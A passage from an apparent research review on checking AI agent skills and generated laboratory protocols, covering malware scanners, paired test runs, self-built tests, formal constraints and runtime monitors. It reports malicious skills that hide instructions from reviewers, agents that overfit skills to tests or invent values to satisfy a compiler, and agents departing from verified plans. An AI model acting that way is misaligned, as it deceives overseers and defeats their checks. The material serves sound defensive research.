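Detection rates can be very different on real attacks alone. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills from public sources, four times its rate on the whole set. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most delivered malware of the kind VirusTotal is built to recognise. The 87.9% figure is therefore more relevant to a user worried about the large campaigns now in circulation, while the lower rate is more relevant to a laboratory that fears an attack designed for it. The threat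 also continues to change. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analysed 35,878 skills and describes malicious ones that conceal their instructions from the people who check them.

Combining several tools doesn't remove the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Guo and colleagues paired the best scanners with tools made for ordinary software packages and for prompt injection. When all three tools had to agree, false alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but detection fell to about 36%. When a flag from any one tool was enough, the combination with Sentry reached 100% detection but also flagged 99.6% of the harmless skills. A tool that reads only code and another that reads only instructions can both miss a mismatch between the code and the instructions.

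These scanners are designed to detect malice, so their scores are weak evidence about dangerous procedures that an agent wrote in good faith. For those, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities before storing it, and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new context. The second check targets the failures in which an agent used a sound tool unsafely. They did not test the proposal.

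Some harmful procedures will pass every check, so what a procedure can do once it is in the library also matters. Under the principle of least privilege, each procedure gets only the access its task requires. A procedure that removes duplicate rows from a table needs access to that table, but not to passwords or the internet. In the registry study, 118 of the 157 malicious skills relied on downloading code, which requires internet access. Many useful skills also need internet access, however, and restricting access does little to prevent harm that a procedure can do with only the access it needs. The financial adviser on ClawHub needed only the user's trust to give bad advice, and a medium-change procedure needs control of the pump, which is enough to ruin a culture.

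## Testing a new software procedure before it is stored

A malware scan can pass a skill that isn't malicious but gives wrong answers. Detecting those errors usually requires running the skill. Li found that libraries with a real admission check usually do better than those that accept whatever the agent proposes. This supports having some check, but it doesn't mean that more checking always helps. How much a test can show depends mostly on whether anyone knows the right answers in advance.

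### Comparing runs with and without the skill

The basic test runs the same task twice, once with the skill installed and once without it. The run without the skill shows what the model can already do, so that those abilities aren't credited to the skill. Agent Skills' *evaluating skills*, the guide that accompanies the SKILL.md format, tells authors to drop any check that passes in both runs, because it inflates the skill's score. When testing a revised skill, authors compare it with the previous version instead of with no skill.

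Each run needs a fresh, isolated environment with the same files and no memory of earlier sessions. Isolation protects the computer from a harmful skill. It also makes the result more reliable, because an agent that has just written a skill may succeed by remembering the solution, and a file left over from the last run may contain the answer. *SWE-Skills-Bench* starts both runs from copies of the same container. Its prompts name the skill, so the results show whether the instructions help an agent that reads them, but not whether an agent would choose the skill unprompted.

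The record of each run helps explain a bad result. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared 947 pairs of runs and found that agents did worse with the skill in 87 of them. In some of these pairs, the run with the skill broke down. In others, the agent found the skill but skipped a verification step or gave a truncated answer. A skill needs a better description if the agent never opens it, and better instructions if the agent opens it but goes wrong.

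The chip company NVIDIA tested more than 300 of its own skills this way. In results from August 2026, the average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. This 41-point gain is much larger than the average of 16.6 points that Li and colleagues found for human-written skills on SkillsBench, but the two scales differ. NVIDIA's software also generates the test cases for each skill, so the cases probably match what the skill covers unusually well.

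### A small test set

Kundel and Chua (2026), in *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, recommend starting with 10 to 20 test requests per skill. Their example has four kinds of request: one that names the skill, one that describes the job without naming the skill, one that places the job in a wider context, and one for which the agent should not use the skill. Here is an invented set of such requests for the csv-deduplication skill shown earlier, which removes repeated rows from a table.

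| Request | Use the skill? | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Use csv-deduplication on orders.csv." | Yes | The file had 100 rows, three of them exact repeats, and now has 97 |
| "Some entries in this customer list appear more than once. Clean it up." | Yes | Two different customers with the same name are both still there |
| "Combine the two sign-up sheets for Friday's workshop and tell me how many people are coming." | Yes | The count includes each person once |
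| "How many orders did each customer place?" | No | The counts are right and orders.csv has not changed |

The customer list would expose the faulty script described earlier, which compares only names. The last request tests the applicability condition, because repeat customers look a little like duplicate records and an agent might apply the skill and delete real orders.

Ordinary software can do most of the checking. It can count rows, compare files and search the record of the run to see whether the agent opened SKILL.md. These checks are quick and give the same result every time. A person or another model has to judge whether a report reads well.

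Schmid (2026), in *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills*, used about 20 tests to improve a skill for programming with Google's Gemini models. The pass rate rose from 66.7% to 100%, and rewriting the skill's description alone fixed five of the seven failures. The 100% probably overstates how well the skill handles other requests, because Schmid revised the skill using these same tests. Setting a few tests aside until the end would give a fairer estimate.

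### How many runs are enough

A faulty skill can pass a single trial by luck because agents behave differently from run to run. Schmid recommends three to five trials per request, but NVIDIA ran only one attempt per task for 85% of its skills. Using a single attempt matters less when averaging over hundreds of skills than when judging one skill.

A few trials can reveal erratic behaviour, but proving that a skill helps takes many more. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, designed an admission check that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and gives the agent a new variant of the task each time, with and without the skill. In a simplified version with a fixed bet, the stake changes as follows:

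- only the run with the skill succeeds: multiply by 1.25
- only the run without it succeeds: multiply by 0.75
- both succeed or both fail: no change

The library admits the skill when the stake reaches 20. If the skill is useless, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole series of variants, the tester can look at the result after each one and stop early. An ordinary significance test does not allow this. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, repeating such a test after each variant admitted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

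With this fixed bet, even a skill that wins every time needs 14 variants (1.25^14 ≈ 22.7). Real skills win less consistently. From the SkillsBench results, Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that certifying a typical helpful skill would take 56 variants, or 135 if the check also limits the share of false passes across a library. The two public benchmarks they examined have 10 and 18 pairs per skill.

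An agent that revises a skill until it passes can end up storing a useless one by chance. In simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times got through a check designed for single attempts 42.4% of the time. Dividing the permitted 5% error among all versions of a skill, which sets a stricter threshold for each, reduced this to 2.4%. A library therefore has to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

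In live trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, the check accepted two helpful skills after 28 and 52 variants. It rejected skills with wrong instructions and one that contained the answers to public examples. Each live study cost less than $10, but only because a program could generate new variants with known answers, and few tasks where an agent searches documents have such a program.

### Unit tests for ToolMaker's tools

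The choice of test inputs matters more when fewer correct answers are known. ToolMaker, a system from Wölflein and colleagues, builds tools from published code. Its model judges each tool on a single example run, without knowing the expected output. To check whether the tools were correct, the researchers held back 42 other test runs with 124 unit tests, small programs that each check one property of the output. The tests covered the structure and values of the results, the files produced, and crashes. A tool counted as correct only if it passed all its unit tests.

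| System and model | Correct tools (of 15) | Test runs passed (of 42) | Unit tests passed (of 124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaker, GPT-4o | 12 | 37 | 116 |
| The same, with a summary of the article | 11 | 34 | 113 |
| ToolMaker, o3-mini | 9 | 28 | 107 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 6 | 19 |

ToolMaker's results come from old models, but they still show that the share of unit tests passed can be higher than the share of tools that are correct. With o3-mini, ToolMaker passed 86% of the unit tests, but only 60% of its tools were correct. One tool made with GPT-4o, for checking biomarkers in pathology images, passed four of its six unit tests but failed both of its test runs. Many unit tests check easy properties, such as whether a file exists, so a tool can pass them even when its main result is wrong.

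In the published algorithm, ToolMaker stops only when the model accepts the example run, so the three incorrect GPT-4o tools presumably passed that check. One of them predicts which parts of a protein touch each other. It passed 13 of 15 unit tests but failed on a sequence with a masked position, because the example input had none. When the researchers added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all the unit tests. Wölflein and colleagues caution that even a tool that passes every test may fail on unusual or very large inputs.

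### Tests without an answer key

An agent facing a new problem may have no held-back tests, but it can still write its own without access to the true pass criteria. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) gives typical examples, such as checking whether the expected file exists, whether a table has the required columns and whether the numbers are physically reasonable. These checks catch broken output, but a flood estimate that is twice the correct value may still pass them.

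OpenSkill, the skill-writing system from Yan and colleagues, makes its self-built tests stricter by basing them on the facts from its second search. The separate model session that writes them sees the task and the files the skill produced, but not the skill's code or the conversation in which the agent wrote it. The aim is to keep the tester from adopting the writer's assumptions. The tester gets the expected values from the retrieved facts or recalculates them from the input. In the flood task, two of its tests might look like this (the numbers are invented):

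```
assert len(result) == 12                   # stations in the input file
assert result["station A"].flood == 1450   # published estimate
```

If any test fails, the writer gets a list of the failures and must correct the skill's scripts. It may not edit the output directly, since that would fix one answer and leave the procedure wrong. The cycle ends when every test passes, or after three repair attempts.

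Yan and colleagues compared the final verdicts of the self-built tests with those of SkillsBench's hidden tests in 84 cases. A skill earned reward only if it passed every hidden test.

| | Earned reward | Earned none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the self-built tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the self-built tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Two measures summarise the table:

- precision, the share of passing skills that were good: 33 / 58 = 56.9%
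- recall, the share of good skills that passed: 33 / 41 = 80.5%

The recall looks respectable, but the precision has to be compared with the success rate across all 84 skills, of which 41 (48.8%) earned reward. A pass raises the chance that a skill is good by only eight points, to 56.9%. A failure is more informative because it lowers the chance to 30.8% (8 of 26).

Used as an admission check, these tests would have rejected 18 of the 43 faulty skills and admitted the other 25. They would also have rejected eight good skills. The share of faulty skills in the library would have fallen from 51% to 43%. The sample is small, so the true precision (the share of passing skills that are good) could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%. Yan and colleagues' significance test (p = 0.035) suggests that the verdicts contain some information.

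Of the 25 false passes, twelve were skills that passed 81% of the hidden tests on average and failed on a few details. Counting these near-misses as good would raise the precision to 78% (45 of 58). Another eleven passed about half of the hidden tests, typically with well-formed output that contained wrong numbers, and two failed every hidden test. Some of the disagreement between the self-built and hidden tests may come from the agents. The self-built tests examined files from the session in which the skill was written, while the hidden tests examined later runs by fresh agents, which may have followed the skill less well.

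For five of the eight wrongly rejected skills, the self-built tests failed to run at all, often because the task, such as a security patch or a computer-checked proof, did not suit the testing software. The other three skills passed 89% to 97% of their self-built tests and failed one or two that were too strict.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the self-built tests follow the true outcomes "closely enough to gate skill generation on their own". They also report that, in 15 sampled tasks, these tests covered 120 of the hidden tests' 135 purposes (88.9%). A language model judged coverage only by whether some self-built test addressed the same purpose. A test can address numerical accuracy and still have the wrong expected value or too loose a tolerance.

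Even perfect tests with that coverage could still produce many false passes. The sampled tasks averaged nine hidden tests each, and a skill had to pass them all. If each purpose had an independent 88.9% chance of being covered, the chance of covering all nine would be only 35% (0.889^9). The real figure is probably higher because the gaps were clustered.

The 84 cases therefore don't support using these tests alone to decide what enters a library. The gains on the social reasoning problems suggest that the tests are more useful for repairs. Failed tests can help an agent find a bug even when passing every test is only weak evidence that a procedure is correct.

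### Adding a second check

A library could require each skill to pass two sets of self-built tests. Suppose the second set has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. About 80.5% of good skills would pass each set, as would 58.1% of faulty ones (25 of 43). Of the original 84 skills, the expected numbers that pass both are:

- good skills: 41 × 0.805 × 0.805 ≈ 26.6
- faulty skills: 43 × 0.581 × 0.581 ≈ 14.5

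The precision would rise to 26.6 / 41.1, or about 65%, so more than a third of the stored skills would still be faulty. The checks would also have rejected more than a third of the good skills. Reaching a precision of 90% would take seven independent checks, and only 22% of good skills would pass them all.

The two sets of tests are also probably not independent. If the same model writes both from the same task description, it will tend to misread the same sentence and overlook the same unusual input. A fresh session removes the memory of the first attempt but not the model's misconceptions. If both sets made exactly the same errors, the precision would stay at 56.9%. Using a different model as the reviewer might make the errors more independent.

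### When more revision makes a skill worse

Allowing more rounds of repair can lower an agent's score. Yan and colleagues varied the limit on the social reasoning problems with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent scored 82.7% with up to three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. It scored 81.6% without any skill, so the skill helped slightly with up to three rounds and hurt with five or ten.

Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, where the skill adapts to its tests at the expense of the real task. This makes sense when some of the tests are wrong. Early failures are likely to come from real bugs, but once the agent has fixed those, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from wrong tests. The agent then has to break a correct procedure to pass those tests.

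Overfitting also happens when the feedback is accurate. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) tested six methods that revise skills after practice tasks. Of 21 final skills that improved results on the practice tasks, only five kept the full improvement on new tasks. After many rounds of revision, a skill can become a list of fixes for particular tasks.

Rewriting alone can also make skills worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite human-written skills to improve them, without tests or feedback. Average pass rates on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. The models mostly dropped instructions they would not have written themselves. After thirty rounds, the skills kept 84.2% of the instructions that always appeared in the models'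 own skills on the topic, but only 23.1% of those that never did. Restoring the lost instructions recovered much of the performance. Some of OpenSkill's decline may therefore come from lost content rather than from bad tests.

A sensible precaution is to keep every version of a procedure and choose among them with tests that were not used to revise them. OpenSkill instead edits its skills in place and uses the last version, even if an earlier one was better.

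### A verifier that develops with the skill

Self-built tests could also improve as the skill improves. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, pair a generator, which writes the skill, with a verifier, which writes the tests. Both use the same model in separate sessions, and the verifier sees the task, its input files and the output, but not the skill. They work in a loop:

1. The generator writes a skill and runs it.
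2. The verifier tests the output. If a test fails, the verifier explains the likely cause, and the generator revises the skill while the tests stay fixed.
3. When every test passes, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. The generator learns only whether the skill passed.
4. If the skill failed, the verifier writes harder tests and the loop continues, with up to five rounds of hidden tests.

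Keeping the tests fixed during repairs gives the generator a stable target. A failure on the hidden tests then shows that the fixed tests were too easy, without revealing what they missed.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the system on 85 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, and removed parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Setting | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| Background documents only, no skill | 42.4% |
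| Generator and hidden tests, no verifier | 41.1% |
| Human-written skills | 53.5% |
| Full system | 71.1% |

Without the verifier, the generator did no better than an agent that only read the background documents, even though it could revise its skill up to five times after learning that it had failed. The verifier's explanations seem to account for most of the remaining gain. The two reduced versions ran only once each, but a difference of nearly 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

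The 71.1% is not a fair estimate for a library without an answer key, because hidden tests determined when the system continued and which version it kept. The final evaluation then used the same tasks. The comparison also omits the case most relevant to a new problem, a version that uses only self-built tests.

The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how reliable the verifier's approval was. Each task needed 2.4 rounds of hidden tests on average, or about 204 rounds in total, and each round began after the skill had passed every self-built test. Of the 85 skills, 75 eventually passed the hidden tests, so the hidden tests confirmed only about 37% of the verifier's approvals (75 of 204). This figure is lower than a count by task would be because it counts difficult tasks several times. Passing the hidden tests didn't guarantee reliable reuse either, since 88% of the skills passed once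 during development but the average pass rate in later runs was 71.1%.

In one task, the verifier was first too lenient and then too strict. The skill had to calculate a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from measurements of its star's brightness. It passed all 15 self-built tests but only three of the four hidden ones, because the verifier had accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate. The verifier later became stricter and rejected a period of 3.24156 days because its own calculation gave 3.24158, although the skill used a more accurate method, which the generator had adopted after repeated failures on the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden tests are still needed as the final authority, so for a new problem someone would have to supply at least a few answers from outside the system.

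## Formal constraints on generated protocols

Some mistakes in a protocol can be found without running it, such as a step that tells a pipette to draw 3 ml from a dish containing 2 ml. If a laboratory writes down the rule that a pipette can't draw more liquid than a dish contains, in a form that ordinary software can read, the software can reject the step and the agent can correct it before any equipment moves. This check takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time, but it finds only the kinds of mistake that someone has described in advance.

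### Limits that software can check

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks ways to impose a limit by strength. The weakest is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never overfill the dish", which the model may ignore. A program that checks every volume against the dish's capacity is stronger because it can reject a value that is too high. The strongest is to leave out the function that an action requires, so that an agent can't empty a dish, for example, because it has no function for doing so.

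Generated protocols mostly need the middle kind, since an agent that changes medium has to be able to remove liquid. The model writes the protocol in a format with fixed rules, a program lists the steps that break a limit, and the model revises those steps until the program finds no violations or the attempts run out. OpenSkill's self-built tests work in a similar loop, but limits from an instrument's manual don't depend on a model's understanding of the task.

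Chemists had a checkable format for syntheses, XDL (also written χDL), before language models could write in it. An XDL script describes a synthesis with abstract commands such as Add, Stir and Filter, applied to named reagents and vessels. A compiler called the Chempiler translates the script into instructions for a particular laboratory's equipment. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* notes that a laboratory can therefore validate a protocol before running it. In 2023, CLAIRify added a language model that wrote XDL from plain-language instructions. A verifier checked the script, and the system added any error messages to the model's prompt for the next attempt.

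### A protocol language with units and containers

In June 2026, the biomanufacturing company Bota Biosciences released the Biology Protocol Language (BPL). According to the accompanying paper, *Towards autonomous biology* (Bota Biosciences, 2026), every quantity in BPL has a unit, every reagent has a physical form and every container has a state. The compiler can therefore reject a protocol that adds milligrams to millilitres or pipettes a powder that no earlier step has dissolved. It also tracks the state of each container, including how much liquid each dish holds.

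Protocols in such languages look like short programs. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Culsma*, present a related language that scientists and machines can both read. Culsma's *Core Concepts* declares a tube and moves 5 µl into another container like this:

```
tube(label = "Target", capacity = 100uL)
target << [source:5uL];
```

To see what tracking a container can catch, take the medium change again. Suppose the dish holds up to 3 ml and now contains 2 ml, and the laboratory wants to replace half of that. After each step, the compiler calculates

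new volume = old volume + volume added − volume removed

and rejects the protocol if the result is below zero or above the capacity. Here are five versions that an agent might write.

| What the agent wrote | Volume in the dish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 ml, add 1 ml | 2 → 1 → 2 ml | Accepted |
| Remove 1 ml, add 1,000 ml | 2 → 1 → 1,001 ml | Rejected: the dish holds 3 ml |
| Remove 3 ml, add 3 ml | 2 → −1 ml | Rejected: the dish contains 2 ml |
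| Remove 2 ml, add 2 ml | 2 → 0 → 2 ml | Accepted, but replaces all the medium |
| Remove 1 ml, add 1 ml of the wrong medium | 2 → 1 → 2 ml | Accepted |

In the second version, the agent wrote millilitres instead of microlitres. The compiler can report which step exceeds which capacity, and that is usually enough for a model to find the mistake. The last two versions are physically possible, so they pass these rules, although either could ruin the culture.

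BPL also requires authors to state their implicit assumptions. A language that requires a number would reject a blank like the "null" volume in BioMARS 2.0. This is an improvement, but in an automatic repair loop a model can satisfy the compiler by inventing a number, and the compiler would accept any removal of up to 2 ml. It would be safer to send missing values to a person and let the model repair only errors it can resolve from the source.

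BPL-COGEN translates ordinary written procedures into BPL. It combines the compiler with a 30-billion-parameter language model that the developers trained further for this task. The model revises its translation until the compiler finds no violations. On 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, BPL-COGEN had an overall fidelity score of 95.1, measured against the published protocols.

Like LabCompiler's fidelity scores, this score measures agreement with the source, not the share of protocols that would work in a laboratory. The developers' two accounts also differ on what the repair loop contributed. The paper gives 95.1 as the result of the whole pipeline, but Bota Biosciences calls it first-pass consistency and reports a rise to 98.6% after two rounds of feedback. If Bota's account is right, the loop removed about 70% of the remaining disagreement (3.5 of 4.9 points).

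The developers also tested BPL in the lab, by building a collection of genetic constructs that produce a fluorescent protein and by moving a chromatography method to a higher-pressure instrument. In each case, a single BPL source gave reproducible results across different set-ups, including work by hand and with a pipetting robot. These two demonstrations show that the language can describe real experiments, but not how often the same source will give reproducible results across set-ups.

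### Checking against the laboratory's equipment

A protocol can be physically possible but require a machine the laboratory doesn't own. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* works inside the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules tasks on laboratory instruments. It gets a description of the available devices and tasks, then writes the protocol as a graph of tasks linked by their dependencies. EOS checks that every device exists, that the dependencies contain no cycles, and that the values have permitted units and sizes.

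EOS returns all the errors it finds in one batch, so an agent can correct five unrelated mistakes in one revision. A checker that stopped at the first error would require five. If the agent is unsure what the scientist wants, it can ask up to ten questions instead of guessing, but the agent decides when to ask.

An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 65 attempts at colour-mixing protocols in a simulated laboratory, and 97% needed no correction from a person. The agent may have corrected its own errors several times before delivering a protocol. One of the two failures was a missing line in the accompanying program. In the other, the protocol mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. Each remaining task was presumably valid, so checking devices and values would not reveal the missing step. A checker that tracked containers could detect it, because the mixing station would have no beaker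 when mixing began.

### A state machine and a rule engine

The EOS agent has to call the validator itself. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which came second to ProtoPilot in the comparison of written protocols, does not leave this decision to the model. It controls the work with a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules.

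Five signals determine the next state. Three indicate whether the system has background knowledge, a draft protocol and device code. The other two indicate whether the draft has passed a scientific review by a language model and whether the code has passed a physical check. The program applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. The first rule is to repair code that failed the physical check, and the second is to revise a draft that failed the review. The code can run only after it passes the physical check.

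A rule engine does the physical check. This is ordinary deterministic software that compares each step of a protocol with written limits, here for 22 instruments. For a protocol P, the result is

K(P) = ∏(o in P) ∏(c in Ω(o)) Check(o, c)

where o is an operation, Ω(o) is the set of limits for the instrument that performs it, and Check is 1 if the operation respects the limit c and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ∏ means that all these values are multiplied together, so a single violation makes the whole result zero.

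For example, a half change of medium takes two transfers of 1,000 µl, one out of the dish and one into it. The limits for the pipetting robot include these three:

- the volume is between 0.5 and 1,000 µl
- the tip suits the volume
- the source holds more than the robot will draw, with an allowance for liquid the tip can't reach

If the agent chooses a 300 µl tip for the second transfer, one of the six checks fails, so the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and the state machine sends the code back for repair. Averaging the checks would have given 83%, which seems nearly acceptable even though the protocol can't run.

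Liu and colleagues compared BioProAgent with other methods on 41 simulated synthetic-biology experiments. The agents in the table used Gemini 3 Flash. In direct prompting, a model writes the code from a single request. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT are general agent designs, and they had the same tools as BioProAgent, including the rule engine.

| Method | Physical compliance | Parameter accuracy |
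|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, five models | 97.1% to 99.6% | 20.5% to 29.5% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflexion | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

BioProAgent's 95.6% is an average score, not the share of protocols that complied. Each piece of code starts at 100% and loses 20 points for every critical violation and 5 for every warning, with a minimum score of zero. BioProAgent therefore lost an average of 4.4 points per experiment, slightly less than the penalty for one warning, while ReAct lost about 80, the penalty for four critical violations.

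ReAct could have called the rule engine but often didn't. When Liu and colleagues removed the state machine from BioProAgent, compliance fell to 4.9%, but it was still 90.2% when they removed the two checks instead. The state machine's fixed order of work therefore seems to account for most of BioProAgent's advantage over ReAct.

An agent can fail to repair its code even when it is forced to keep trying until the code passes the check. In a separate test with 30 pieces of deliberately damaged code, BioProAgent repaired 90%, while ReAct repaired none. A version of ReAct that could not stop until the rule engine approved also repaired none and got stuck in a loop every time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the large data files that filled the model's input. BioProAgent replaces these files with short references, which leaves more room for dealing with the error.

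### Permitted steps and correct steps

The models that wrote code from a single request had the highest compliance in the table and some of the lowest parameter accuracy. Liu and colleagues explain that these models defaulted to simple, cautious code. A protocol with few operations has few chances to break a limit. Even an empty protocol would get a perfect compliance score, because the score is a product, and a product with no factors equals 1.

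Compliance measures whether steps stay within the written limits, not whether they do what the experiment requires. Parameter accuracy comes closer to measuring correctness, but a language model assigned that score by combining the completeness of the steps, the completeness of their settings and the accuracy of the values. BioProAgent's 61% is therefore not the exact share of values it got right. The score is about twice the best result from direct prompting, but it suggests that much of the code was still wrong even though it broke few rules.

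Automatic repair can turn a forbidden step into a permitted but incorrect one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent requests a centrifuge force of 25,000 g, which exceeds the 15,000 g limit, and the repaired code uses 15,000 g. This protects the centrifuge, but particles settle more slowly at the lower force and would need about 67% more time in the same rotor (25,000 / 15,000 ≈ 1.67). If the agent changes only the force, the material may remain in the liquid that the next step discards. A rule engine should therefore report which values the repair changed, so a scientist can decide whether the experiment still makes sense.

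Liu and colleagues state that the chance of an unsafe action is approximately zero, on two assumptions:

- the registry of instruments covers all the physical constraints
- the system correctly translates what the scientist meant into the identifiers of particular devices and containers

Both assumptions are demanding. The registry's published examples limit speeds, temperatures and volumes, but such limits would not stop a robot from emptying bleach and acid into the same waste bottle. The system is designed to abort when there is a risk outside the registry, but it can do so only if it detects the risk. The second assumption can fail during a repair. In another example, the agent refers to an undefined "buffer_x", and the system replaces it with a defined container, "trough_1". If that trough held the wrong buffer, the protocol could still pass the checks on volume, tip and position.

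These checks are already used outside simulation. OpenAI had GPT-5 design experiments for a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, to find cheaper ways of making a protein in extracts of broken-open bacteria. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a validation program accepted only properly specified designs that the laboratory's equipment could carry out. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. A design could pass the check and still give poor results, because the check was meant only to keep out designs that the robots could not perform. An instrument maker's own software and trial runs in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, can find further reasons why a design cannot be run.

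### Contracts for software skills

A software skill has few physical limits, so its author has to write other limits for it. A contract states what must be true before the skill runs (the preconditions), what must be true afterwards (the postconditions) and what the skill may use (the permissions). Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, add a list of known failures, which helps with the later upkeep of a library. Here is an invented contract for the csv-deduplication skill:

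```
before:   the file exists and has a header row
after:    1. no two rows in the result are identical
          2. every row in the result was in the original
          3. every distinct row in the original is in the result
may use:  read and write this file; no internet access
```

A script that deleted every row would satisfy the first two postconditions but fail the third. The faulty script that compares only names also fails the third. Apart from the order of the rows, only one result satisfies all three conditions, so here any permitted result is also correct.

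Few procedures have such a convenient contract. A contract for the flood skill could require one positive estimate per station, but wrong values could still pass, as they could with the self-built tests. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) also warns that a contract that is too rigid may reject valid behaviour or take too much work to maintain. Contracts probably work best for procedures whose results are hard to produce but easy to check.

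Contracts can also make repairs more precise. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's draft of a web skill into separate steps, each with a condition that must hold afterwards. If a run fails, a program reports the step and one of five error codes. For instance, NOT_FOUND means the button or field is missing from the page, and ASSERT_FAIL means the action happened but didn't have the expected effect. The model then changes only the part responsible. The table gives success rates from March 2026 on MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks.

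| Method | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Self-written skill, no repair | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Skill rewritten as free text after a failure | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Contract, without locating the faulty step | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Contract, with unrestricted edits | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Full system | 77.5% | 81.0% |

Rewriting the text after a failure didn't help, which fits earlier evidence that models damage skills when they rewrite them freely. On 100 harder web tasks, the full system raised GLM's success rate from 12.5% without a skill to 28.1%, and Qwen's from 28.1% to 37.5%. Unrepaired skills did worse than no skill, with success rates of 9.4% for GLM and 10.9% for Qwen. The repair loop used the same kind of programmed success check that determined the scores, so these gains depend on having such a check, which may not exist for a new problem.

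### Permissions and the order of work

Permissions are easier to verify than results because checking them doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) aims to prove that a skill never uses a capability it hasn't declared, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The method treats a skill's scripts and the language model separately.

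For a script, an analysis program reads the code without running it and calculates a set that includes every effect the script could have. If this set stays within the declared permissions, so does the script. The analysis may reject a harmless script whose effects it can't determine, but it should not approve a script that exceeds its permissions. No comparable analysis exists for the model, so the runtime (the software that executes the agent's commands) has to intercept every command and refuse those outside the declared permissions.

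Another program then searches for command sequences that would break the guarantee. With ten permissions and one extra symbol for everything undeclared, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight commands, few enough to search completely. Metere demonstrated the tools on a sample skill, so it is unclear how many ordinary skills they could certify.

A proof of this kind would stop the csv-deduplication skill from sending the customer list to a stranger, but not from deleting half the customers, because the skill needs permission to write to the file. A skill can also pass the check by declaring every permission. Metere regards this as the less dangerous mistake because an operator can see the excessive permissions, but that helps only if somebody reads them before installing the skill.

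Withholding tools can also enforce the order of work. *Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) describes a code-repair skill that at first shows the agent only a tool for collecting evidence about the fault. The tool for changing code appears once the agent has some evidence, and the agent can't finish until the repaired program passes its checks. In a benchmark of six agent programs, the paper's program ranked third on average and used about 48% fewer tokens per task than the average of the other five. The drawback is that anyone writing a skill has to supply code and rules as well as plain instructions, although a model could help.

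### Proving a plan and enforcing rules while it runs

Many mistakes involve the relation between steps. To catch the deleted quenching step, for example, a rule must require a quenching step on the same cells before the wash. *Sapien* (2026) expresses such rules as patterns over the whole history of an agent's commands, and permits a command only if the history can still be extended into an allowed sequence.

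*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of steps before the agent acts. The model combines standard procedures from a library, each with a contract, into a plan. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every command meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible path obeys the rules. For instance, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it, so the formal rule requires that a check on the same reservation found no flown flights before the cancellation. One plan in the paper checks only that the booking is less than 24 hours old, so the verifier rejects it and the model has to add the missing check.

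The library made these proofs much easier. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted attempts when the model could use the stored procedures, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything into one plan. The verifier relies on each stored procedure's contract instead of rechecking its steps. This saves work, but a wrong contract can undermine every plan that uses the procedure.

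A proved plan doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent may depart from it. With verified plans but no enforcement, only 80% of airline task runs with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini 3 Flash obeyed all the rules. He and colleagues added a monitor that checks every command just before it runs and blocks violations, which raised both figures to 100%. The table gives the results for the full system with Claude Opus 4.6 in November 2026. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

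| Tasks | Success, best other method | Success, Soteria | Runs without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 56.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Retail (114) | 46.5% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Files, documents and command line (43) | 11.6% | 18.6% | 100% |

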